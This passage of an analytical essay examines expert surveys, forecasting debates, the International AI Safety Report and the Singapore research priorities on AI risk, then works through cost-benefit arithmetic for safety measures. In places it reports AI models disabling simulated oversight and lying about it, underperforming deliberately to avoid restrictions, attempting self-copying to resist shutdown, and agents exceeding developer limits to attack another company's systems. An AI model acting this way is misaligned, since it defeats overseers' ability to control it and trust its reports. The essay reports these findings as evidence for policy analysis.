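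They cite one source for this sentence, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), which *Science* published in 2024. Its 25 authors, many of them eminent, call it a "consensus paper", but the consensus is only among themselves. They didn't survey the field, so the citation can't support a claim about the whole field. Their abstract also mentions "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. This doesn't quite contradict the paper's claim to consensus, since people can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing how it would happen.

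Scher and colleagues then offer more evidence, which is mixed. They cite the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which shows that hundreds of prominent people wanted to make the risk a priority. They also cite the 2023 survey's question about long-run outcomes, on which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result once machines can outperform people at every task. Some of the 62% who gave less than 10% might still call a 5% chance of extinction a significant threat, as many people would, but the survey didn't include that question. Song and colleagues cite the same 2023 statement just after reporting the lack of consensus, and treat it as part of a "diversity of opinion".

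The treaty proposal doesn't need the sentence. Its introduction already says that experts disagree, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would demand a strong response from governments. "Many leading researchers consider this a serious threat" would have been accurate and would have supported the argument just as well. The stronger wording makes the proposal easier to attack, because anyone who checks the reference will find that it doesn't support the claim.

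The documents from 2023 and 2025 both support a narrower claim, that tests cannot reliably show that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate such a capability but cannot reliably rule it out, because the system may behave differently in a slightly different setting. Song and colleagues write the same about today's tests, for harmful behaviours as well as capabilities. The contributors in Singapore included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and officials from several governments. They commented on successive drafts, which is weaker evidence of agreement than each of them endorsing every sentence, but stronger than one group's account of what others think.

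"Nobody can yet show by testing that an advanced AI system is safe" is a claim about today's methods, not a forecast, so even someone who puts the chance of loss of control at 0.01% can accept it. It will alarm fewer people than "AI could escape human control", but it is much easier to defend, and it gives listeners information that "cannot be ruled out", taken literally, does not.

### Eight weeks of argument

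If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion might bring them to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the risk, nine superforecasters and two experts in the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other people in the effective altruism community.

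The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The table gives the median forecast of each group.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
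| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's final estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

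The two groups' medians were much closer on the thousand-year question, differing by a factor of only 1.3. That question covered more outcomes as well as more time. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the world's population because of misaligned AI, and a world in which AI had pushed people's average rating of their own well-being below 4 out of 10. The institute suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

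This looks like the agreement that supporters of shared claims want, but it has limits. Many participants on both sides stressed that they could not confidently predict the distant future, so the 30% and 40% figures may partly be guesses. Someone told that AI may do severe harm within a thousand years could also reasonably decide that there is no hurry. Neither question was specifically about loss of control. The institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI systems they can't control would not count. One reader of the institute's summary on the forum LessWrong, whose views were otherwise close to the concerned group's, complained about the focus on extinction, which they considered perhaps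 five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

Many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one said. Another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies and a 25% chance. These people would accept that an AI catastrophe is a real possibility, although they put it at roughly one in a thousand this century. So a low estimate doesn't always mean that an expert dismisses the risk, and an expert's probability is a poor guide to which meaning of "cannot be ruled out" they would accept. The sample can't show how common this combination is, because it had only 11 sceptics, nearly all of them professional-standard forecasters rather than AI researchers, and people who find the subject silly are unlikely to spend 80 hours on it.

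The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can operate on their own, including by resisting attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. These forecasters expected to keep disagreeing about catastrophe even if they saw evidence that AI systems can evade human control.

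### A shared claim can expire

Until recently, experts agreed most firmly that existing AI could not cause a loss of control. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report recorded "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities" to do so. Both sceptics and worried experts could accept this claim, because the worry was about later systems.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still considered the claim true but qualified it more. They saw "early signs of relevant capabilities" in current systems, but nothing strong enough to make a loss of control possible. They gave several reasons:

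- A system would need to work alone for long periods, and the agents of the time reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and adapted badly to obstacles.
- It would need to keep running despite attempts to shut it down, and models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new computers, such as passing the identity checks of cloud computing companies.
- It would need to combine these abilities with evading oversight, over long periods and in the real world. Models had disabled simulated oversight and lied about it in laboratory tests, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

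The self-copying test results that the report reproduces are for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already at least a year old when it appeared. The report also explains why such tests can underestimate a model's abilities. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

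The systems have since improved. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of task that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown about 2.7 times in the ten months from February to December 2026. The true figure could be higher, because METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate. If task lengths also grew twice as fast, they would have increased about sevenfold, and half an hour of reliable work would have become more than three hours.

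In the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI's agents got past their developer's limits and attacked another company's real systems. This was not a loss of control as the report defines it, but it showed that such behaviour can happen outside laboratory simulations. The claim that it was confined to simulations had been an important part of the case for reassurance in February.

The AI Security Institute's letter, which Burnham quoted in November, warned about what could happen, so it does not show that the systems of late 2026 can cause a loss of control. The February claim may still be true, but the conclusion many people drew from it, that there was plenty of time, is now weaker. Christiano's estimate of about 10% for an AI takeover within a year makes little sense if the necessary capabilities are still far off.

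The word "current" causes much of the trouble because it refers to different AI systems every few months. Someone who repeats a claim about current systems months later is making a new claim on old evidence. Anyone making such a claim should give its date and source, as in "In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems were not yet capable of this", and check whether anything has changed since. Worrying claims can also become false. Campaigners will have to stop saying "nobody can yet show by testing that an advanced AI system is safe" if researchers find a reliable way to test for safety.

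"Cannot be ruled out" has the opposite weakness, because new evidence of danger can never make it false. It was true of Christiano's estimates in both September and November, and it would still be true if he came to think a takeover more likely than not, though it would then be a badly misleading description of his view.

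## Do experts agree that safety research deserves more priority?

An expert who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still want more safety research, so the claim that "safety research deserves more priority" should attract wider agreement than any claim about what AI could do. Researchers have surveyed large groups of experts on this claim, in nearly the same words, for several years.

### The question behind the 70%

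The best evidence comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which also produced the 5% median estimate for extinction. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 of the respondents "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with the priority it had at the time, and 70% answered "more" or "much more".

AI Impacts had asked the same question in 2016 and 2022. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full breakdown of answers for both years.

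| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

Support for more priority rose from 49% to 69% (the rounded rows add up to 68%), and almost all of the change was a shift from "about the same" to "much more". Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and hundreds of experts signed the Statement on AI Risk, but support rose by only one percentage point.

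That doesn't necessarily mean opinion had stopped moving. Respondents in each round compare safety research with its current priority, so the 2023 respondents wanted an increase on top of whatever had happened since 2022. Their answers go out of date for the same reason. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore now have government institutes that work on AI safety, and some people who answered "more" in October 2023 may think governments have since done enough.

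Grace and colleagues defined "AI safety research" for respondents as any AI-related research whose main aim is to minimise AI's risks rather than to improve its capabilities. Their examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying programs (proving mathematically that they do what their designers specified), and doing policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Some respondents also saw a fifth example, developing methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models.

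The extra example made no detectable difference to the answers (p = 0.56), perhaps because respondents already had a broad idea of safety or because few read the list closely. Either way, a researcher who fears extinction and one who fears unfair loan decisions could both answer "much more", and the 70% figure doesn't show how many of each there were.

### Priority over what?

People can say that society should prioritise something more without saying what should get less. Only one question in the surveys names what safety research competes with. It starts from a version of the alignment problem described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who warns that a highly capable system with a badly specified goal will do what people asked for rather than what they wanted.

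In 2023, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But when Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it is to work on alignment today, respondents did not generally rate it above other problems in AI. The 2022 answers were similar. AI Impacts reports that 27% of respondents that year considered work on alignment more valuable than work on other AI problems, 33% about as valuable, and 40% less valuable.

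The gap between 69% and 27% doesn't cleanly measure how people respond to a trade-off, because Russell's argument covers only part of safety research. The word "today" also matters, because respondents in 2022 as a group didn't expect an even chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2059. Someone who expects a problem to arrive in 37 years can consistently call it very important and leave it for later. That reason for waiting is weaker now. Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 wrote that AI behaviour that undermines human control is already a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

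Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster, and 27% preferred the current speed. If the people who answered this question had similar views to those who answered the one on priority, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want AI to slow down. A campaigner who cites the 70% as support for a pause is therefore counting many people who oppose one.

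A smaller survey did find a majority for caution over speed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. Few people would oppose an acceptable balance, though, so this is weak evidence that researchers would give anything up for it.

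### Concerned, and doubtful about the concern

Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts found similar support for a related claim, with about 77% agreeing that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. People in industry rejected this second claim slightly more firmly than safety researchers did, but the survey included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers.

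However, 43% of the same experts said that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% said that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least one respondent in five must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. These views are compatible, because a person who puts the risk at 2% may think it well worth spending a career on and also think that anyone who says 50% is exaggerating.

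In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If these respondents were typical, at least a quarter of AI researchers both wanted more safety research and believed that much of the concern came from such misunderstanding.

Field also tested how well experts know the arguments, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the idea fairly well or well and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, leaving 16% who knew a little. Field's abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

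So most of those who think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe can't have reached that view through one of the main arguments for it. Some may have other reasons, such as criminals misusing AI. Others may be agreeing with something that sounds responsible, as most people would agree that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, and the survey included an experiment that could have supported this. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings:

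- an excerpt from Russell about alignment
- an older warning about technology in general, by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* article on malicious use of AI, which served as the comparison because it did not mention AGI or existential risk

Participants rated the same statements before and after reading, and their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Reading one excerpt for a few minutes is also a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. The eight-week forecasting debate was a much stronger test, and it barely moved the sceptics either.

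### Asking researchers to name their own worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London object to surveys like the 2023 one. They think that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future, hides their uncertainty, and excludes other ideas of what the risk is. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and asked participants, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

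The team analysed 4,260 questionnaires, about 4% of those sent out, and 3,718 people answered the open-ended question. The team sorted these answers into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0% and existential risk to 3.4%.

The team reports that only 3% of researchers prioritise existential risks. This slightly understates concern about advanced AI, because related worries were counted in other categories. Adding the categories for alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of these categories, which is still a small minority.

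*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by one member of the team (Karanam), goes further, with a headline that continues "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned. Drivers asked for their biggest worry about their car would probably mention repair bills more often than a fatal crash, but they would still want airbags. Similarly, a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is already happening. The survey also found that only 9% of researchers think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but the others could still want much more work on the risks.

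The London survey does rule out any claim that AI researchers worry most about loss of control. It found that they worry most about what people will do with AI. Grace and colleagues found the same, although the London team criticises their survey and has opposite ideas about how to question researchers. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents about eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools at 73%.

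Beliefs about the future of AI explain some of the variation. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Among those who did not, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

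On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies add no new measures against them. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, all 24 figures fell. The figure for dangerous capabilities dropped to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

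These figures are easy to misread because "catastrophic" was defined broadly, to include, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide damage to things like democracy and privacy. A hundred billion dollars is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year. An expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to keep growing could have given a high figure without expecting any deaths.

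The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about 70 times lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. But the institute counts only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so the two groups may disagree much less than they appear to. Hubinger's 10% for the death of everyone and the Delphi study's 10% are also estimates of very different things.

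The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues set a strict test of consensus for their questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. They set no such test for severity, where they report the average of the experts' probabilities. They note that the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. A few very high answers may have raised these averages, as happened in the 2023 survey.

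The participants were not a cross-section of AI researchers either. They needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 came through professional networks or a public form that allowed self-nomination. Each participant rated only the dangers they specialised in, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the figures.

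The study is stronger evidence for doing more about AI's risks than for doing more research. The experts thought that ordinary measures would nearly halve some of the largest risks, but the team didn't ask which measures work or what they cost. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% were power concentration, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards built into AI models can't resolve the economic and political causes of such problems, and that these call for competition policy and labour protections.

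### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

A group with stronger reasons to disagree has produced a detailed list of research priorities. On 18 and 19 May 2026 the Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries to update a list from a similar meeting a year earlier. The updated list, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared in July. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from government bodies in Britain, South Korea, Japan and India.

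The writers started from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent a draft to all the participants and to a 14-member steering committee, which included Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the meeting. The contributors took part as individuals, so their employers haven't endorsed the result. They agreed on four areas of research:

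- **Risk assessment:** measuring what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, with tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it.
- **Development:** building systems that do what their designers specified, for example by keeping information about weapons out of training data.
- **Control:** monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong.
- **Societal resilience:** preparing for failures that nobody prevented, for example by fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

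Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough. The contributors also called for faster growth in public and private investment, though they didn't name an amount, because spending on AI's capabilities still outpaces spending on safety.

The 2026 list is probably the best evidence that people can agree on safety research without agreeing on the probability of the risks. Participants in the 2025 meeting did not reach consensus on how likely loss of control is, but the 2026 list still includes research on assessing and preventing it. Employees of American and Chinese companies that compete fiercely could support the same list, partly because they can share some kinds of safety research without losing much competitive advantage. Singapore AISI compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate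 on aviation safety.

Like the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, however, the people who went to Singapore can't be taken to represent the whole field. Neither LeCun nor Narayanan is among the contributors. The organisers had already decided that safety research matters, and the attendees commented on which kinds should come first.

### One word for many kinds of work

The Singapore list covers filtering images of child sexual abuse out of training data, chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, and AI systems that conceal their real aims from testers. It leaves out policy research, which Grace and colleagues gave as an example of safety research in their survey. So the 70% who wanted more safety research in 2023 were not endorsing the same thing as the people who met in Singapore.

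The wording can change even within one project. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) presents its results as priorities for "reliability and security" research, while another version on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML calls the subject "safety and security". Funders who accept that safety research deserves more money still have to choose which areas to support. The project asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas by importance and by how much progress seemed possible. The most promising included tests for dangerous abilities, such as deception and hacking, and better oversight of AI agents.

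Some harms may be preventable without more research. The contributors in Singapore considered the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards. They added that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A government that responded to calls for "more safety research" only with grants would do little about these cases.

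### Who gains from more research

Researchers in almost any field will say that society should spend more on it. O'Donovan and colleagues advise being sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a financial or political stake. Many of the contributors in Singapore, and many people who qualified for the Delphi study, work for institutes and nonprofits whose budgets depend on AI safety.

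The suspicion fits the 2023 survey less well. Its respondents had published at general AI venues, and most presumably did not work on safety. Many of them would lose funding if society moved money from other AI research to safety research. They might have been thinking of new money, some of which they could apply for. But people who only wanted to promote safety research would probably have rated alignment as more valuable to work on than other problems, and in 2022 only 27% did.

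The survey's 15% response rate is a more serious worry about the 2023 figure. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a large bias and found none, but the majority among respondents may not hold across the field.

### What a careful message can say

The surveys support a sentence like this one:

In a large 2023 survey, 70% of the AI researchers who answered said that society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

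"Most AI researchers" would be a fair short form if the date stays, but "experts agree" would not, because 11% of the 2022 respondents wanted less priority for safety research and another 20% were content with what it had. Saying that most experts want more research *to prevent loss of control* would also go too far, because nobody has asked a large sample of AI researchers that question. Respondents who answered "more" could have been thinking about bias, fraud or software that fails in hospitals. The closest evidence is the 54% who called Russell's version of the alignment problem at least very important, but that majority is smaller, and respondents had doubts about whether to work on the problem now.

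A writer who wants to mention loss of control has more support from Singapore. The writer can accurately say that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of leading American and Chinese AI companies, helped draw up a list of research priorities that includes keeping advanced AI under human control. The Delphi result needs its definition of "catastrophe" in the same sentence, since a reader who hears of 18 risks with a 10% chance of "catastrophe" won't think of a $100 billion loss. A finance minister couldn't tell from these statements whether to spend ten million or ten billion on safety research.

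## What follows from the shared claims without an agreed number

A finance minister who knows only that experts agree AI risk is serious still has to find out what a measure would cost, how much of the risk it would remove, and whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost.

When other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, Chappell often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. People who agree that the risk is serious can be just as unclear about whether they disagree over its size or over how big a risk must be to justify a given sacrifice. Simple arithmetic helps separate these two disagreements.

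### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, L the loss it would cause in dollars, C the cost of the measure, and r the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. The measure lowers the probability by r × p, so on average it prevents a loss of r × p × L. It is worth its cost when r × p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / (r × L)

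The right-hand side is the break-even probability. A decision-maker doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below that line.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and each life is worth $1 million, so L is $8,000 trillion. A research programme that costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is $100 billion / (0.01 × $8,000 trillion), or about 0.13%. A worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI that costs $50 trillion, mostly in lost output, and removes 30% of the risk breaks even at $50 trillion / (0.3 × $8,000 trillion), or about 2.1%.

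| Probability of catastrophe | Value of removing 1% of the risk | Research at $100 billion? | Value of removing 30% of the risk | Halt at $50 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion | No | $240 billion | No |
| 0.4% | $320 billion | Yes | $9.6 trillion | No |
| 5% | $4 trillion | Yes | $120 trillion | Yes |
| 25% | $20 trillion | Yes | $600 trillion | Yes |

The last three rows are close to the medians of the superforecasters, the 2023 survey and the summit's attendees. People with these estimates can all vote for the research programme without first persuading one another of anything, although the highest estimate is more than 60 times the lowest. They can't all vote for the halt, because someone who puts the risk at 0.4% would pay at most $9.6 trillion for it, and agreeing that "the risk is serious" would not change that person's mind.

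Someone who puts the probability at 0.01% would reject both measures at these prices but would still pay up to $8 billion for the research. Grilo, who puts it at one in ten million, would pay up to $8 million. That probably explains how Grilo could agree with Chappell that there should be some investigation and still object to calling it urgent.

Proposals for demanding measures do tend to require an estimate of the probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines whether countries would keep to an agreement limiting AI. Its answer depends on assuming that the probability of doom without coordination is at least 10%. Under that assumption, it concludes that a country would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning the AI race before cheating looked rational. It also acknowledges that if the risk looks very low, an agreement may be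 unnecessary.

The probability also has to match the period and the size of the loss being considered. A minister who used AIRO's forecast for 2030 (0.47%) would refuse the halt, while one who used its forecast for 2050 (6%) might accept it. But those forecasts include catastrophes that kill only a billion or so people, an eighth of the loss in the example. For a loss that size, the halt's break-even probability rises to about 17%. Combining a probability based on one definition of catastrophe with a loss based on another can therefore give a misleading answer.

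### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The research programme looks like an easy choice only because it is assumed to remove 1% of the risk. If it removes 0.1%, the break-even probability rises to 1.25%, and the programme is no longer worthwhile for the person at 0.4%. If it removes 0.01%, the break-even probability is 12.5%, and the programme is worthwhile only for the person at 25%. The large surveys did not ask how much risk extra safety research would remove, so the 70% who wanted more of it may disagree about that as widely as they do about the probability of doom.

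The value assigned to a life matters as much. US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million. If everyone's life is valued at that amount, the halt breaks even at a probability of 0.21%, so the person who puts the probability at 0.4% now supports it.

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount, but it shows that people make large sacrifices over risks well below 1%.

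Jones then builds a model to find the best level of spending. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he tries.

These results, from a March 2025 draft, look too high on Jones's own inputs. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to count only one year of spending instead of ten. If it counted all ten, even the first dollar would be worth spending only if the risk were above roughly 2.4%. The person who puts the risk at 5% should then want a large programme,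 while the person who puts it at 0.4% should want none unless research works better than Jones assumes. So the case for research can also depend on the disputed probability if the programme is big and its effect is small.

The hardest input to estimate for a halt is what the world would give up. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI does all the work and consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, but AI may kill everyone at the start. They calculate the highest extinction risk at which building the AI is still the better choice.

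The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra income stops making people better off, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, that risk is about 45% if the coefficient is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and 0.001% if it is 2. (The text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table shows that 0.0028 is a fraction.) The benefit of consumption has a ceiling only if the coefficient is above 1, and in that case no amount of wealth compensates for much risk of losing everything.

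Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave, though they warn that nobody knows whether these estimates apply to humanity as a whole. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 5% and agree about AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about building such systems because they differ about the value of money.

### Backing the work without settling on a figure

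Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute, wrote in October 2026 that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone that a particular position on extinction risk is right. His decision to join still makes sense, because even a very low probability of extinction would justify the time he spends advising. His estimate could move from 0.4% to 25% and back without giving him a reason to resign.

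The post also shows that some decisions do depend on the number. Gowers doesn't need a probability to sit on a panel, but he would need one to decide whether to rearrange his life. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he wonders whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He admits that he long resisted thinking hard about the subject because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities it might bring. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

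Tsimerman's figure of eight million lives depends on mathematicians cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that is a fiftieth of the total, twice the reduction from the $100 billion programme in the example. Gowers writes that the work is worth doing "if" mathematicians can achieve this.

Others are less careful to separate small commitments from large ones. *AI Might Kill Everyone*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, puts doom at only a few percent, mentions a philosopher who puts it at about 30%, and says that "whatever the numbers are precisely", people should be doing more. It then asks readers to give some money or consider changing careers. Whether to donate hardly depends on the exact probability, but whether to change careers might. For one commenter, the probability decides whether people should do more. The commenter gave the same tiny estimate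 as Grilo, partly because a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of only one in 100,000 per decade from all causes.

### Pascal's mugging

Because the calculation multiplies a probability by a loss, a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

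Something similar happens if L includes people who haven't been born. If we add 100 trillion future people, each also valued at $1 million, the research programme breaks even at a probability of one in ten million, which is exactly Grilo's estimate, and the halt breaks even at about one in 600,000. If a sceptic gives a lower probability, a campaigner can add more future people to offset it. That is a good reason to distrust this step, and a public message that relies on it will probably strike many listeners as a trick.

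The example above counts only people alive now and values each life at a tenth of the American figure. Jones's main case also ignores future generations. The probabilities aren't tiny either. The superforecasters' 0.4% is slightly higher than the COVID-19 mortality rate that Jones uses. In Pascal's mugging, the mugger wins by raising the prize whenever Pascal doubts him, which isn't possible when the loss is fixed at 8 billion lives.

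The objection is stronger against r. For someone who puts the risk at 0.4%, removing 1% of it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 25,000, and nobody could observe whether the research had done so. A campaigner can pick that 1% almost as freely as the mugger picks the fortune. Researchers can partly answer the objection by showing that their methods fix failures people can see, such as models that cheat on tests, but people would still have to judge how much that lowers the risk of extinction.

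### Precautions have risks too

Cass Sunstein, who described incompletely theorized agreements, also criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before they have proof of it. His main objection is that there are risks on every side. Halting AI might prevent a catastrophe but also delay a treatment that would have saved millions of people, so a principle that forbids all serious risks forbids both developing AI and halting it.

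The legal scholar John McGinnis uses this kind of reasoning to argue that there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which quotes him and argues that governments have an international duty to regulate, replies that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. When nobody can attach probabilities to a potential catastrophe, Sunstein thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", as long as regulators choose the least costly way of getting it.

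Lost benefits are already part of C, but a measure that creates new dangers needs an extra term. If the measure adds a probability q of an equally large loss, the break-even probability becomes C / (r × L) + q / r. For example, if a halt adds a 1% chance of such a loss by pushing development into secret military projects, its break-even probability rises from 2.1% to about 5.4%, and the person who puts the risk at 5% now opposes it.

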